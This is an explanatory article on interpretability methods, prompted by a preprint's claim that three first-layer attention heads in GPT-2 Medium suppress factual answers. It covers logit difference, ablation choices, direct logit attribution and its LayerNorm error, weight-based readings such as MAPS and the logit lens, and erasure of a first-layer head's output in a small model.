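# First-layer attention heads that suppress factual answers, and how early components shape later computation

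## What does an attention head write, and what does it mean to suppress an answer?

*Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* (2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, claims that three attention heads in the first layer of the language model GPT-2 Medium lower the scores of correct factual answers and make the model more likely to hedge. It also claims that later layers do not fully undo this.

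GPT-2 Medium is one of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Like almost all current language models, it is a transformer, a neural network that turns text into a sequence of vectors and passes them through a stack of layers with the same design. It is also "decoder-only", which means that each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions, and that the model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another.

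### From a prompt to a probability

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Each word in this prompt is one token. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector, called the embedding, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position. The result is five vectors, one per position, each with 1,024 entries in GPT-2 Medium.

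Each of the five is the starting value of a running sum. Every later component reads the sum, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Whatever a component adds stays there for all later components to read, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative, which is called erasure.

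A layer adds to the stream twice. First, its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both read a copy of the stream rescaled by LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). The preprint singles out three of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads. Researchers count layers and heads from zero, so L0H2 is head 2 of the first layer. The same label in another model refers to an unrelated head.

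After the last layer only the vector at "is" matters for the next token. It passes through one more LayerNorm and then meets the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a single number per token, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) traces how GPT-2 Medium answers a prompt about the capital of Poland, a close parallel to the "Paris" example. At layer 18 the residual stream still represents "Poland", and the MLP of layer 19 then adds a vector that turns it into "Warsaw". Transplanting that vector into a nonsense context where the stream represented "China" promoted China's capital. One example doesn't establish the layer for every fact, but it suggests that an answer can form many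 layers after the first, which leaves open how a first-layer head could lower it.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

A head does two separable things. It decides how much to draw from each available position, and it transforms what it draws. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

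$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad A_{i} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that the head reads at position $j$, $X_{\le i}$ stacks the vectors up to position $i$, and $d_h$ is the head's internal width (64 in GPT-2 Medium). The matrix $W_{QK}$ (for "query" and "key") scores each pair of a current and an earlier position, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ (for "output" and "value") determines what the head writes when it attends to a given vector. The formula omits bias terms.

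Suppose that at "is" a head places a weight of 0.7 on "France" and 0.3 on "The". The head multiplies each token's vector by $W_{OV}$, and its output is 0.7 times the "France" result plus 0.3 times the "The" result. It adds this output to the stream at "is". The other fifteen heads in the layer add their own outputs in parallel.

Softmax attention weights are never negative, so a head cannot suppress an answer by attending to it with a negative weight. If the head's output lowers a logit, the sign comes from $W_{OV}$ and the vectors it acts on. The weights also always sum to one, so the head must attend to something even where its output isn't useful. What it writes in those cases can amount to a roughly constant offset.

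The separation between where a head attends and what it writes also limits what one head can express. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and found heads that raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". What such a head writes depends only on "keep", and the current word only sets how strongly it writes, so the head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". A head that lowers a right answer in one context may likewise do so as a side effect of something it does well in another.

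### Logit difference and odds

To say that a head suppresses an answer, one needs a scale. Most of the work in this field uses the logit difference (LD), the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one chosen alternative. With "Lyon" as the alternative, LD = $z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Lyon}}$. In the ratio of two softmax probabilities the denominators cancel, so

$$\frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Lyon})} = e^{\mathrm{LD}}$$

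and any change in LD multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The preprint reports that LD rises by between 0.40 and 0.85 without the three heads. Since $e^{0.40} \approx 1.5$ and $e^{0.85} \approx 2.3$, the odds of the correct answer over the alternative grow by about half at the low end and rather more than double at the high end. What this means in practice depends on the starting point. If the model begins undecided, at LD = 0, "Paris" goes from 50% of the probability that the two tokens share to 60% or 70%. If it begins at LD = 3.56, the same changes move "Paris" from 97.2% to 98.1% or 98.8%.

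The figure of 3.56 comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which reports it as GPT-2 small's average LD over 100,000 unfinished sentences about two people. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to"; "Mary" is the correct name and "John" the alternative. The model scored the correct name above the alternative 99.3% of the time. LD compares only the two names, however, and the correct name's average probability was only 49%, because much of the rest went to other tokens.

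In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) nevertheless trust LD more than the other common measures. The residual stream is a sum, so a component that adds one unit to LD does so whatever the rest of the model is doing, whereas adding 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They also warn that LD can give false positives. It rises when the right answer's logit rises, but also when the wrong answer's logit falls, so a head that merely favoured "Lyon" would look like a suppressor of "Paris". Crude damage to the model can also raise LD. If the model wrongly prefers the alternative, with LD at −2, any intervention that scrambles its predictions towards uniformity moves LD up towards 0 without improving the model's factual knowledge. They recommend looking at the two logits separately.

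### Direct and indirect suppression

A head can suppress an answer in two ways, and a three-token vocabulary is enough to show both. Each row of the table below gives what one part of an imaginary model contributes to the final logits.

| Contribution to the logit of | Paris | Lyon | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct:** rest of the model | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Direct:** the head | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Indirect:** rest of the model | 1 | 2 | 1 |
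| **Indirect:** the head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Indirect:** a later MLP, head present | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Indirect:** the same MLP, head removed | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the direct case, multiplying the head's output by the unembedding gives a negative contribution to the "Paris" logit. The logits are (3, 2, 1) with the head and (4, 2, 1) without it, so removing the head raises LD from 1 to 2. In the indirect case, the head writes a vector that the unembedding maps to zero, but a later MLP reads that vector and adds only 2 to the "Paris" logit instead of 3. The final logits are the same as in the direct case, with or without the head. Removing the head therefore can't distinguish the two cases by itself, and multiplying its output by the unembedding would reveal the suppression only in the direct case.

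*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. The total effect of replacing a component's output is the change in the final logits when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other component is held at its original value, so the replacement can affect the logits only along the residual stream. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the other components. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a practical way to compute the direct effect, which is to run the model as usual and then, at the end, subtract the head's output from the stream and add the replacement. The last LayerNorm divides by a quantity that depends on the whole stream, so contributions add up exactly only if that divisor stays fixed. McGrath and colleagues fix it at its value in the run without the replacement.

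A head's effect also depends on the position where it writes. In "The capital of France is", only what it writes at "is" can directly affect the prediction of the next token. What it writes at "France" can affect that prediction only if a later head moves the information to "is".

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a clear case of direct suppression in a transformer that places digits in a grid. One mid-layer head lowers a digit's logit throughout a column that already contains it, and raises that logit throughout the column when the digit is absent. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the indirect route with a made-up circuit in which a first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by giving "Prize" a high score. The first-layer head need not raise that score directly, and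 a head that garbled the copy would lower it just as indirectly.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, one at a time, from a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the very last layers had only a sizeable direct effect. These results are for whole layers in a different model, so they do not settle what any single head in GPT-2 Medium does, but they are a reason to require evidence before accepting that a first-layer head affects the answer only directly.

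### Three ways to remove a head

Ablating, or removing, a head means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on one other text.

In the direct case in the table, the head contributes −1 to "Paris", so zero ablation raises LD by 1. If the head's average contribution over many unrelated prompts is −0.8, mean ablation raises LD by only 0.2, because most of the −1 is a constant offset unrelated to France. With resampling, LD rises by 0.4 if the head contributes −0.6 on the replacement prompt, and by 0.1 if it contributes −0.9. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts because single replacements varied so much.

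Both measurements are valid. Zeroing a head's output measures its total contribution, while replacing the output with its mean measures only what is particular to this input. But zeroing has another drawback, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's average output as a kind of built-in bias. Removing that average can disturb them in ways unrelated to the head's function. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation for this reason, and it gave noisy results in their experiments. The record for version 1.0 of *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* describes its intervention as zeroing the three heads.

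### Measuring a hedge

Hedging, in the sense that matters here, is a matter of how the model spreads its probability, and the usual measure of spread is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_w P(w) \ln P(w)$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is 0 when one token has all the probability. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, at $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats for three tokens and about 10.8 for GPT-2's full vocabulary. In the worked example, the logits (3, 2, 1) give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and an entropy of 0.83 nats. Removing the head changes the probabilities to 84%, 11% and 4% and lowers the entropy to 0.52 nats, so this head both suppresses "Paris" and flattens the distribution.

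Entropy can change while LD stays the same. For example, lowering the logit of "the" from 1 to −5 and leaving the others alone reduces entropy from 0.83 to 0.58 nats, but LD stays at 1. A model can also be confident in a false answer, in which case entropy is low and LD is negative.

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and 40 at 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%), the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Lower is better, but a low ECE doesn't prove that a model knows the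 answers. A model that answers every yes-or-no question with 50% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

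## How is a head's output read as a list of tokens it promotes and suppresses?

Multiplying a head's output by the unembedding gives one score per token. Sorting the scores puts the most promoted tokens at the top of the list and the most suppressed at the bottom. Researchers can do this with the head's output on a single prompt. They can also multiply the head's weights directly, without a prompt, which gives a list for each token the head might attend to.

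### Reading one prompt: direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes a head's output $c$ at the last position and passes it through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding as if it were alone in the stream. Within the LayerNorm, subtracting the mean is a linear operation, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and the learned scale can go into the next matrix. Only the divisor has to stay fixed for contributions to add up, so DLA uses the standard deviation $\sigma(r)$ of the complete final stream $r$ from an ordinary run for every component:

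$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \left(\frac{c-\bar c}{\sigma(r)} \odot \gamma\right) W_U$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean of the entries of $c$, $\gamma$ is the learned scale, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The exact direct effect, as defined by Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, lets the divisor change when the head's output goes:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\,W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)\,W_U$$

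A small model shows how the two can differ. Its stream has two dimensions and its vocabulary has three tokens. As in GPT-2, the same vectors serve as embedding and unembedding: "France" is (2, 0), "Paris" is (1, 1) and "Lyon" is (−1, 1). The head under study has

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The context is "Lyon France", and at "France" the head puts weight 0.25 on "Lyon" and 0.75 on "France" itself. Multiplying the embeddings by $W_{OV}$ gives (2, 1) for "Lyon" and (−2, 0) for "France", so the head writes 0.25 × (2, 1) + 0.75 × (−2, 0) = (−1, 0.25). The dot product of this vector with the vector for each token is −0.75 for "Paris", −2 for "France" and 1.25 for "Lyon".

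Now suppose the final stream, including the head's output, is (2, 2). The example divides this by its root mean square, which is 2. It leaves out the learned scale and doesn't subtract the mean, because doing so in two dimensions would leave only one free number. Without the head, the stream would be (3, 1.75) and the divisor would be 2.46.

| Token | DLA | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | +0.625 | +0.509 |
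| Paris | −0.375 | +0.066 |
| France | −1.000 | −0.443 |

The tokens rank in the same order in both columns, but the sign for "Paris" differs. The head lowers the undivided score of "Paris" from 4.75 to 4. It also shortens the stream, which reduces the divisor by enough that the final logit rises slightly. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Lyon" falls by 1.0 according to DLA and by 0.44 in fact.

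Another reason not to treat a single negative score as suppression is that softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits, so a head that lowers every token's logit by 0.375 changes no probabilities. In the example, the average DLA score is −0.25, so "Paris", at −0.375, is only 0.125 below the average.

### How accurate DLA is in GPT-2

The toy exaggerates the error because one head accounts for a large part of its stream, but the error is also large in a real model. Baroni and colleagues compared DLA with the exact direct effect on the logit of the correct next token for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

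They then took away the cause. In each LayerNorm they replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned the model briefly after each change. GPT-2 Medium needed 500 training steps in all and ended with a loss of 2.76 on held-out web text. A control model with the same fine-tuning and its LayerNorms intact reached 2.74. (Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

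The DLA error was exactly 0% in the version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, because the two formulas above are the same when the divisor is constant. Fine-tuning alone did not reduce the error, which was 58% in the control model. The 0% error applies only to direct effects. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not significantly improve attribution patching, a fast approximation of the effect of swapping activations between prompts and letting later layers respond.

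The 49% average error means that a small negative DLA score is weak evidence of suppression unless someone has also computed the exact effect. That average is over all the heads of the smaller GPT-2, so it doesn't give the error for a first-layer head in GPT-2 Medium or show how often the sign is wrong.

Freezing the divisor also hides one kind of effect completely. A component can write a vector that lengthens the stream but has about the same score for every token, so its DLA list shows almost nothing. The larger divisor then shrinks all logits towards each other, which makes the model less confident. GPT-2 Medium has neurons in its last MLP that work like this, and Baroni and colleagues studied the three strongest. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also more confident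 overall. The average entropy of its predictions was 2.53, against 2.86 in the original, and its expected calibration error was 0.034, against roughly 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

### Reading the weights: a token-by-token matrix

A single prompt shows what a head wrote once. To see what it would write for any token, one can multiply the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row per token, by the head's OV circuit and the unembedding:

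$$M = W_E\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

For GPT-2 this matrix has 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns, or about 2.5 billion entries. In the toy model it has nine:

| If the head attends to | France | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Paris | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lyon | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Sorting a row by value ranks the tokens that the head promotes and suppresses when it attends to that row's token. If the head attends only to "France", it promotes "Lyon" (+2) and suppresses "Paris" (−2) and "France" (−4). A column shows which attended tokens raise or lower one particular logit. In the "Paris" column, attending to "France" lowers the logit and attending to either city raises it, so this head does not suppress "Paris" in general. Elhage and colleagues write the same matrix transposed, with attended tokens as columns.

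Adding 0.75 times the "France" row to 0.25 times the "Lyon" row gives −2, −0.75 and 1.25, which are the scores from the prompt reading before the division by 2. They match exactly because the toy head's input contains only token embeddings. The input to a head deep in a real model also includes the outputs of many earlier components, so $M$ is only an approximation for that head.

The matrix has billions of entries, so people need to summarize it. The simplest summary is the diagonal, which contains each token's effect on its own logit. A head with a large positive diagonal copies, meaning it raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. A strongly negative diagonal indicates copy suppression, as in L10H7 of GPT-2 small. The toy head's diagonal is −4, 1 and −1.

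Eigenvalues summarise copying more loosely. An eigenvector is a mixture $v$ of attended tokens for which the head's scores are proportional to the mixture itself, so that $vM = \lambda v$. The tokens in the mixture raise one another's scores as a group if the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, and lower them if it is negative. The toy matrix has eigenvalues 2, −6 and 0. The eigenvector for 2 mixes France, Paris and Lyon in the proportions 2 : 5 : 3, and the eigenvector for −6 contrasts France and Paris with Lyon in the proportions 2 : 1 : −1. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here −4. A common copying score divides that sum by the sum of their absolute values, which gives −4/8 = −0.5 on a scale from −1 (pure suppression) to 1 (pure copying).

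A GPT-2 head has an internal width of 64, so $M$ has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. Multiplying the factors of $M$ in a different order gives a 64-by-64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues, so finding them takes less compute than the size of $M$ suggests.

Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a model with one attention layer and no MLPs had mostly positive eigenvalues, which matched what they saw when they inspected the matrices by eye. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. They treat mostly positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. The toy head is a mild example, since the mixture with eigenvalue 2 raises itself as a group although "France" and "Lyon" each lower their own logits.

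A more basic limitation of these summaries is that a copying score can't show whether a head suppresses factual answers. A head that lowers "Paris" when it attends to "France" does so through an off-diagonal entry, and a head could have thousands of such entries and still have a copying score near zero.

### Raw and effective embeddings

The matrix also depends on which vectors are used as input. Models like GPT-2 use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, which is a reason to doubt that raw embeddings describe the input to later heads. If a token's embedding went straight to the unembedding, the score of "Obama" after "Barack" would be the dot product of their two vectors, and so would the score of "Barack" after "Obama". Real text isn't symmetric in this way, so some component has to change the token's vector before the model can predict well. The first MLP is a natural candidate.

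Researchers therefore often run each token's embedding through MLP0 and use the result, the effective embedding, in place of the raw one:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \mathrm{MLP0}(W_E)\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) list using the effective embedding as a known variant of the matrix and attribute it to *Successor Heads*. Another variant applies the final LayerNorm to each row before the unembedding, which they attribute to Wang and colleagues. The effective embedding is still an approximation because it leaves out what the first layer's heads bring in from other positions, which changes from prompt to prompt.

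This correction doesn't work for a first-layer head, which reads the stream before MLP0 has added anything to it and so never receives the effective embedding. Its input is the raw embedding plus the position vector, rescaled by LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues apply LayerNorm once to every row of the embedding matrix, which is exact in their models because those models keep position out of the stream. In GPT-2, the position vector changes both the input and LayerNorm's divisor, so the same token gives slightly different results at different positions.

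The input side of $M$ is thus more accurate for a first-layer head than for any later one. This advantage does not extend to the output side, because $M$ leaves out the first MLP and the 23 later layers that come between the head and the unembedding in GPT-2 Medium.

### GPT-2 Medium's weights in vocabulary space

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, applied this kind of reading to all the weights of a transformer, including the MLPs, with GPT-2 Medium as the main example. They argue that if a residual stream vector $x$ can be read as a list of token scores $xE$, where $E$ is the unembedding, then any matrix that acts on $x$ should be readable as acting on that list. Rewriting the matrix this way requires another matrix $E'$ that undoes $E$. The obvious choice is the pseudo-inverse, the standard substitute for an inverse when a matrix isn't square.

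They chose the plain transpose of $E$ instead. Interpretation always relies on the top of the list of 50,000 scores, so the inverse has to work when the rest are missing. In a test on random vectors, they kept only the 1,000 largest entries and measured how well the original inner products were preserved. The transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10, where 1 would be perfect. Since GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, projecting a head's OV circuit with the transpose gives the same matrix as $M$ with raw embeddings and no LayerNorm.

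Many of the resulting lists have a recognisable theme. In GPT-2 Medium, the highest-scoring pairs for L19H4 link British spellings such as "realise" and "colour" to "Whilst". L16H6 links Indian cities and states to one another, and L18H1 links words for women to women's first names. However, Dar and colleagues picked these heads by hand from the model's 384, and all of their OV examples from GPT-2 Medium come from layer 12 or later. They also list only the 50 largest entries of each matrix, which show what a head promotes. The most negative entries would show what it suppresses.

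They also checked the projections against the running model. They fed 60 film reviews to GPT-2 Medium and, in each layer, took the weight vectors most active at a given token. The top tokens of those vectors overlapped more with the top tokens of the stream at that point than with those of a randomly chosen stream vector. This supports the idea that weights and stream share a vocabulary, but it is little evidence about any individual head.

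A different approach breaks the OV circuit into simpler parts before reading it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of pairs of directions, each with a strength $s_k$:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_k s_k\, a_k^{\top} b_k$$

When the head attends to a vector that points along $a_k$, it writes along $b_k$. Projecting each direction onto the vocabulary gives a list of tokens. Millidge and Black (2022) did this for attention heads and MLPs and used a language model to label the lists. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits them with noticing that the directions are often interpretable. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) applies the same approach to MLP weights as an alternative to training a second model to interpret the first.

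SVD leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $a_k$ and $b_k$ doesn't change their product. A list with "Paris" at the bottom therefore doesn't show that the head suppresses "Paris" unless we also know whether the vectors it attends to point along $a_k$ or against it. Elhelo and Geva make the related criticism that Millidge and Black's method does not account for which inputs map to which outputs.

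### MAPS: scoring heads for specific relations

Elhelo and Geva's own method, MAPS (for "Mapping Attention head ParameterS"), tests a head for particular off-diagonal patterns. One starts from a relation $R$, such as country to capital, and a set $D_R$ of token pairs that express it, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). The score is the share of pairs $(s, t)$ for which the target $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in the row $m_s$ of the source token:

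$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

To score suppression, we look at the $k$ highest entries of $-m_s$ instead. The toy head's negated "France" row is 4, 2 and −2, so with $k = 2$ the pair (France, Paris) counts as suppressed. For GPT-2, $k$ was 10 for most relations, and a head counted as implementing a relation when at least 15% of the pairs passed.

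They tested 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B in size. To check the scores against behaviour, they gave the models short prompts such as "This is a document about England", applied the unembedding to each head's output at the last word, and computed the same score from the result. When the head could attend only to the last word, the two scores in Llama-3.1 8B correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations, including 0.85 for country to capital, but at only 0.46 for product to company.

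A second check was to zero the outputs of the heads that scored highest for mapping a country to its capital. In Pythia 12B, this reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%, and accuracy on control tasks hardly changed, from 89% to 90%. The scores evidently identify heads that matter for the task. But up to 150 heads were removed at once, so the result is stronger evidence about the group than about any one head.

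MAPS also recovered the heads in GPT-2 Medium that earlier work had linked to copying words from the context and producing capitals, and found 46 more in that model with similar operations. Depending on the model, 20% to 36% of the heads that implemented any relation implemented at least one that was suppressive.

Most of these heads were in the middle and upper layers. Elhelo and Geva found the same trend across layers when they dropped the predefined relations. For each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they collected the 30 tokens that the OV circuit amplified most, took the five highest-scoring outputs for each, and asked GPT-4o to name a pattern if there was one. It named one for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but for only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o agreed with human judges about whether a pattern existed.

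Elhelo and Geva suggest that the early layers may compute general-purpose features for later layers and not yet work in the space of output tokens. If so, the low coverage reflects a limit of the method more than an absence of function. A low MAPS score for suppression is also weak evidence against suppression, because an answer counts only if it is among the ten most suppressed of 50,257 tokens. A head that lowered every capital along with thousands of other words would score zero, even if the effect on the logit difference were large. A high score reflects only the effect's rank, not its size.

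### The logit lens and learned translators

The same difficulty with early layers appeared in an older method that reads the whole stream at once. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the stream $x^{\ell}$ after layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$\text{logit lens: } \mathrm{LN}(x^{\ell})\,W_U \qquad\qquad \text{tuned lens: } \mathrm{LN}(x^{\ell}A_{\ell} + b_{\ell})\,W_U$$

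Applying the logit lens after every layer gives a series of provisional predictions, which show roughly where the model settles on an answer. Ignoring LayerNorm, the logit lens output at a given layer is the sum of the DLA scores of the embeddings and all components up to that layer.

The model is trained only on its final output, so an intermediate stream need not be readable in this way. An early layer can represent "the capital of France" in any form that later layers can use. The unembedding may turn such a vector into a list of unrelated tokens even though the vector contains the information.

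The tuned lens addresses this by training a translator for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_{\ell}$ and an offset $b_{\ell}$, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The translators are trained to make the decoded prediction at each layer match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. If early layers use rotated or shifted coordinates, the translator can learn to undo the rotation or shift. Elhelo and Geva propose using similar learned linear mappings to improve MAPS in early layers.

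A translator helps in studying a suspected suppressor, but it measures something different from the logit lens and DLA. Those methods measure what a vector would do if it reached the unembedding unchanged. A translator is trained to predict what usually follows from a given stream vector, so it includes an average of what later layers do. If a first-layer head's output lowered "Paris" only after translation, that would point to an indirect route, but the later layers might not use the vector that way on the prompt at hand. Translators are also trained on whole stream vectors, and a single head's output may look quite different from those. Determining what the head does still requires an intervention on the model itself.

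## Why can this reading mislead for a first-layer head?

Direct logit attribution treats a head's output as if it reached the end of the model unchanged. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, call this the continuity assumption. In one narrow sense it always holds, because the final stream is an exact sum of everything the components wrote:

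$$r = x^{0} + \sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_{h} a^{\ell,h} + m^{\ell}\Big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP. If a first-layer head writes the vector $c$, then $c$ is one of the terms, and no later component can remove it. But every later component computes its own term from a stream that contains $c$. One of those terms may include $-c$, or may raise or lower the answer's logit in response to $c$. The head's DLA score includes only the direct effect of $c$ on the logit, not these later effects.

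In GPT-2 Medium, 368 heads and 24 MLPs come after a first-layer head and can respond to its output, while only one MLP comes after a last-layer head.

### Erasure in GELU-4L

Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components clear out vectors that later layers no longer need. A transformer has many more neurons and head outputs than its stream has dimensions, so space in the stream should be scarce. In a study published at a workshop in November 2024, Janiak and colleagues looked for such components in GELU-4L, a small GPT-2-style model with four layers of eight heads and a 512-dimensional stream. Neel Nanda had trained the model on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code.

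The study centres on L0H2 of GELU-4L, which has nothing but its label in common with the L0H2 of GPT-2 Medium. To follow the head's output through the model, Janiak and colleagues defined the projection ratio, which measures how much of a vector $b$ is present in a vector $a$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

If $b$ is (2, 0), the ratio is 1 for $a$ = (2, 3), 0.25 for (0.5, 3) and −1 for (−2, 3).

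They ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data, with the stream at each stage as $a$ and L0H2's output as $b$. The ratio was close to 0 before the head wrote, stayed near 1 from then until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

They then used the output of each later component as $a$. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 had consistently negative ratios, which means that their outputs partly cancelled L0H2's. The median ratio for their summed output was −0.907, so they typically erased 90.7% of what L0H2 had written. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

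A head could write in the opposite direction for unrelated reasons, so Janiak and colleagues also tested whether L0H2's output caused the erasure. They subtracted that output from the vectors that the six heads transform and write, but not from the vectors that determine where the heads attend. The ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the six heads' own ratios went close to zero. So the heads erase L0H2's output because they read it. The ratio still fell after layer 2 in this altered run, which suggests that later components also erase some of L0H2's output.

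### How erasure distorts the DLA score

To see how this affects DLA, Janiak and colleagues took the model's two highest-ranked tokens at every position in 30 more samples. They computed how much L0H2 and the six erasing heads each contributed to the logit difference between the two tokens. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that vanished when they removed L0H2's output from the heads' input. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702. The best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so the erasing heads removed, on average, about 0.61 of every unit of logit difference that DLA attributed to L0H2. The remaining 0.39 isn't necessarily L0H2's real effect, because components after layer 2 can remove more of it.

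They also looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output, and for each token wrote a prompt that made it the natural next word.

| Prompt | Model's top two tokens | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom", "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State", "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class, broken off after "def" | double underscore, "get" | 3.02 |
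| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church", "church" | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, DLA gave L0H2 a sizeable positive contribution to the logit difference. Janiak and colleagues then replaced the head's input with its input from each of 300 unrelated texts of the same length. L0H2's contribution hardly changed, though it should have collapsed if the head used the sentence about the cupboard to work out "bottom". The same replacement strongly affected the four heads with the highest DLA scores on these prompts.

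Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test alone supports only the weaker claim that L0H2 pushes "bottom" above "top" by the same amount whatever the text is about. A constant push could still reach the output and act as a bias. The erasure result adds the missing evidence that much of the push does not reach the output.

A first-layer head's negative score for "Paris" could mislead in the same way. The head might write much the same vector in every text, and later heads might remove it. The head would then rank as a suppressor while having little effect on the answer. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging DLA over prompts with different correct answers, because a constant vector raises the scores of some answers and lowers those of others. They also recommend checking DLA against activation patching, which lets later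 components respond to the change.

They note that they studied only one head in one model, GELU-4L. This model is much shallower than GPT-2 Medium and, unlike GPT-2 Medium, has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. It is unclear how common erasure is in larger models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream in a range of Llama and Qwen models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the same measure and interprets negative values as erasure, values near zero as new features and positive values as amplification.

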